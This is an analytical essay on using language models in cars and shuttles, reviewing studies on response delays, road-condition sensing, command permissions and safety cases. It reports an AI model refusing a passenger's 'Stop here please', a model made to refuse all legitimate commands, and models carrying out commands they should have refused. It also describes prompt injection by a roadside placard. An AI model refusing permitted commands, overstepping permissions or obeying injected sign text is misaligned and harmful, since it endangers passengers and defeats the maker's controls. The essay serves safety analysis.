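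### "Stop here please"

*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment by two of these York researchers and their colleagues, one of whom was from Jaguar Land Rover. They gave Talk2Drive 30 spoken commands, ten each for a highway, an intersection and a car park. Software transcribed the speech, and one of four language models chose a command for the car. The researchers compared these choices with those of a simple set of keyword rules. The experiment was designed to find ways the system could fail, not to estimate how often it would.

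| Model | Average delay (seconds) | Longest delay (seconds) | Agreed with the keyword rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 | 4.6 | 17 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 21 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 18 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | over 17.5 | 105 | 19 of 30 |

At 65 mph, a car travels about 90 metres in 3.1 seconds and about three kilometres in 105 seconds. Feakins and colleagues conclude that models that reason at length before answering are unsuitable for cars. That seems too strong as a general rule, since the delays come from one setup and a preview model. Faster hardware or a smaller model in the car could reduce them. But a carmaker needs a guaranteed maximum delay, which a low average doesn't provide.

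The agreement figures don't measure correctness, because the keyword rules were sometimes odd. For example, the rules and all four models responded to "Please speed up" by changing to the left lane. The individual failures are more informative. When someone asked the car to slow down and move right, the transcription for Claude's run came back empty, and Claude ordered a move to the left. When someone said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it couldn't assist with that request, while the other three models and the keyword rules stopped the car.

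GPT-3.5 was very old by 2026, and a newer model might never refuse this command. The refusal still shows how behavior that protects people in a chat can endanger them in a moving car.

Feakins and colleagues treat the refusal as a failure of value alignment, which in ISO/PAS 8800 includes doing what people intend the system to do. They find that the standard covers this subject in only a few short sections, although many AI developers consider it essential to safety. The standard suggests five methods: adversarial testing, robustness testing, an ethical framework, a written specification of values, and reward modelling, which means training the model on judgements of its answers. A carmaker can do the testing itself, but reward modelling is expensive and mostly controlled by the developer. For a rented model, specifying values largely means telling it in plain words how to behave, which Bloomfield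 and Rushby have compared to a fox guarding a henhouse.

The researchers also drafted a safety argument about delayed steering, with one branch for misalignment and one for slow responses. They had to leave parts of both unfinished because, for example, they couldn't say how a safety monitor would recognise a misaligned command. But a carmaker can handle "stop" without a theory of alignment, either by using a keyword rule to send the word straight to the driving system or by giving passengers a button.

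### A model as an ODD sensor

The Volkswagen researchers wanted to use a general-purpose model because it can recognise many kinds of conditions. A carmaker that trained a separate detector for every kind of road marking, sign and surface would need many detectors, and another for each condition it added to the ODD. With a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, the carmaker would only have to add a line to the model's instructions. The model might also recognise scenes, such as construction zones, that engineers can't reduce to a few measurements.

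Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, collected ten photographs for each of 232 conditions, from lane markings to hail. When they gave GPT-4o the whole list and asked what it saw, it found the right condition in 40% of the images. The best instructions divided the list among five imaginary experts, on subjects such as weather and signs, and had each reason step by step. This raised the share to 73% but used about 25,000 tokens (word fragments) per image, not counting the image itself. Asking the model to check its own answers lowered the share to 36%.

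With the best instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 73% of the conditions in the photographs, GPT-4o 72%, Llama 4 Maverick 67% and Molmo 45%. Ünal and colleagues judge 73% too low for a sensor in the car, because a missed condition could let the system drive where it shouldn't. They consider it good enough for checking routes in advance or preparing simulations, where people can catch the errors. The models would probably do worse on the road, since the photographs showed each condition clearly and were mostly taken in daylight. Newer models may well do better.

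On a second set of street images with fewer and more common categories, Gemini found 97.7% of the objects, but 29% of its detections were wrong. GPT-4o found 92.2%, and 18% of its detections were wrong. Ünal and colleagues prefer GPT-4o here because a false detection can cause an unnecessary stop, which is dangerous in dense traffic.

### One model, two jobs

Suppose the shuttle's maker rents one model and considers two jobs for it. Otten, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Systems Engineering*, grade uses of language models by how independently the model acts and how serious a mistake would be. Their scale is for engineering offices, but both factors help to distinguish the two jobs:

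| | Trip assistant | Adviser to the driving system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input | Passengers' speech and the timetable | A camera image every second |
| Output | Spoken answers; requests to stop, open a door or change the temperature | Warnings such as "road closed"; a suggested speed |
| Hazards | Ignores a plea to stop; opens a door on the move; tells a passenger something false | Misses a closure; reports one that isn't there; answers too late; says the road is clear when it isn't |
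| Separate checks | A stop button that bypasses the model; a lock that holds the doors until the wheels stop | Advice can only slow or stop the shuttle; software discards late advice; emergency braking stays on |

The trip assistant will need its checks, because models sometimes carry out commands they shouldn't. Afroze and colleagues gave five models 202 invented voice commands, each with a speaker, a vehicle state and a list of available functions. The models had to choose among seven responses, such as carrying out the command, refusing or asking for confirmation. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, chose correctly in 89.1% of cases. GPT-4o and the two Gemini models each carried out two or three of the 161 commands that they should have refused, questioned or left to someone else. Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a modest computer, carried out 22. General advice to be safe didn't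 help much, because it made an even smaller model refuse all 41 legitimate commands. Afroze and colleagues conclude that independent software must check permissions and the state of the vehicle before the system carries out a command.

Such software is simple for doors. It reads the wheel speed and does not use the model's reasons for opening them. As long as the lock worked, the doors would stay shut while the car was moving, however many times the assistant wrongly tried to open them.

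Checks are less effective at making the assistant dependable. *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tested in-car assistants with 58 functions and 19 rules. On ambiguous requests, GPT-5 succeeded at least once in three tries on 68% of tasks, but all three times on only 36%. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) reports results from a competition based on the same test. Claude Opus 4.8 with a set of checks solved 24 of 30 tasks at least once but only 16 all three times, compared with 20 and 15 for the organisers' baseline. The checks removed mistakes from individual answers, but the model still drafted a different answer each time.

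The adviser is a harder case. If its advice takes two seconds, the shuttle covers about 22 metres at 25 mph, slightly more than it needs to stop. The model's errors do less damage because its advice can only make the shuttle more cautious. If it misses a closure, the shuttle is no worse off than it would be without the model, provided that the maker has not relaxed any other safeguard. But a false alarm stops the shuttle for nothing, and at a rate of one in 10,000 images, this would happen about three times in an eight-hour day of driving. Engineers can add a separate monitor that detects failures of the AI and moves the vehicle to a safe state. According to *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), such a monitor counts as a safety mechanism under ISO 26262.

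The maker will be tempted to count the model's advice in its safety case. Suppose the shuttle's own software overlooks one closure in 100 and the model would catch 73% of those. The maker could then claim that the shuttle overlooks only about one in 370. But that claim depends on the model being right and on both systems not failing for the same reason, such as low sun in a shared camera.

The maker might also want the model to interpret a police officer who waves the shuttle through a red light. A general-purpose model would be most useful here, since ordinary driving software has difficulty with such scenes. But the maker would have to drop the cautious-only rule, because the model would be advising the shuttle to drive on. No simpler system on board can interpret the gesture well enough to check that advice.

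### What stays with the model

Invented facts are the main remaining hazard for the trip assistant. In *Automated Factual Benchmarking for In-Car Conversational Systems using Large Language Models* (2025), an assistant that answered questions about a car told the driver to brake immediately when the lane change warning light came on. The model didn't control the brakes, but a driver who followed its advice could have caused a crash. In *DeepTest Tool Competition 2026* (Sorokin, Vasilev and Pasini, 2026), testing tools competed to find failures in an assistant that answers from the car's manual. The assistant failed 57% of the winning tool's tests. Ordinary drivers would see far fewer errors, because the tests were designed to expose weak points. The shuttle's maker could restrict answers about safety to fixed sentences that a person has approved, but the model would lose much of its flexibility.

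An adviser model that reads signs may also follow instructions written on them, so someone could manipulate it with a placard. This attack is called prompt injection, and Feakins and colleagues list it among the risks they didn't test. Under the cautious-only rule, a prankster with a sign could stop every passing shuttle, which is a nuisance and sometimes a danger. If the model is also allowed to make the shuttle go, the same attack could send it through a red light.

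The supplier can also change the model without telling the carmaker. The carmaker might test the assistant on 6,000 messages in March and learn of an update only when passengers complain in June. In its contract, the carmaker can ask for a fixed version and advance notice of updates, then repeat the tests before each one. Running a model with published weights in the shuttle would remove the dependence on the supplier's servers, but the small ones that Afroze and colleagues tested did much worse than the rented models.

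A passenger could also ask the trip assistant about poisons, as they could with any product built on a general-purpose model. Putting the model in a shuttle adds little to that danger, since the passenger probably already has a chatbot on their phone.

Limiting the model's task therefore does much to prevent physical harm when the car stays safe even if the model is wrong. Waymo's limits on Gemini seem to meet that condition for driving, but not for everything Gemini tells a passenger. They would not be enough for a model that reads a police officer's signals. That use would require evidence that the model itself is reliable, and neither ISO/PAS 8800 nor AMLAS yet explains how to provide it for a third-party model.
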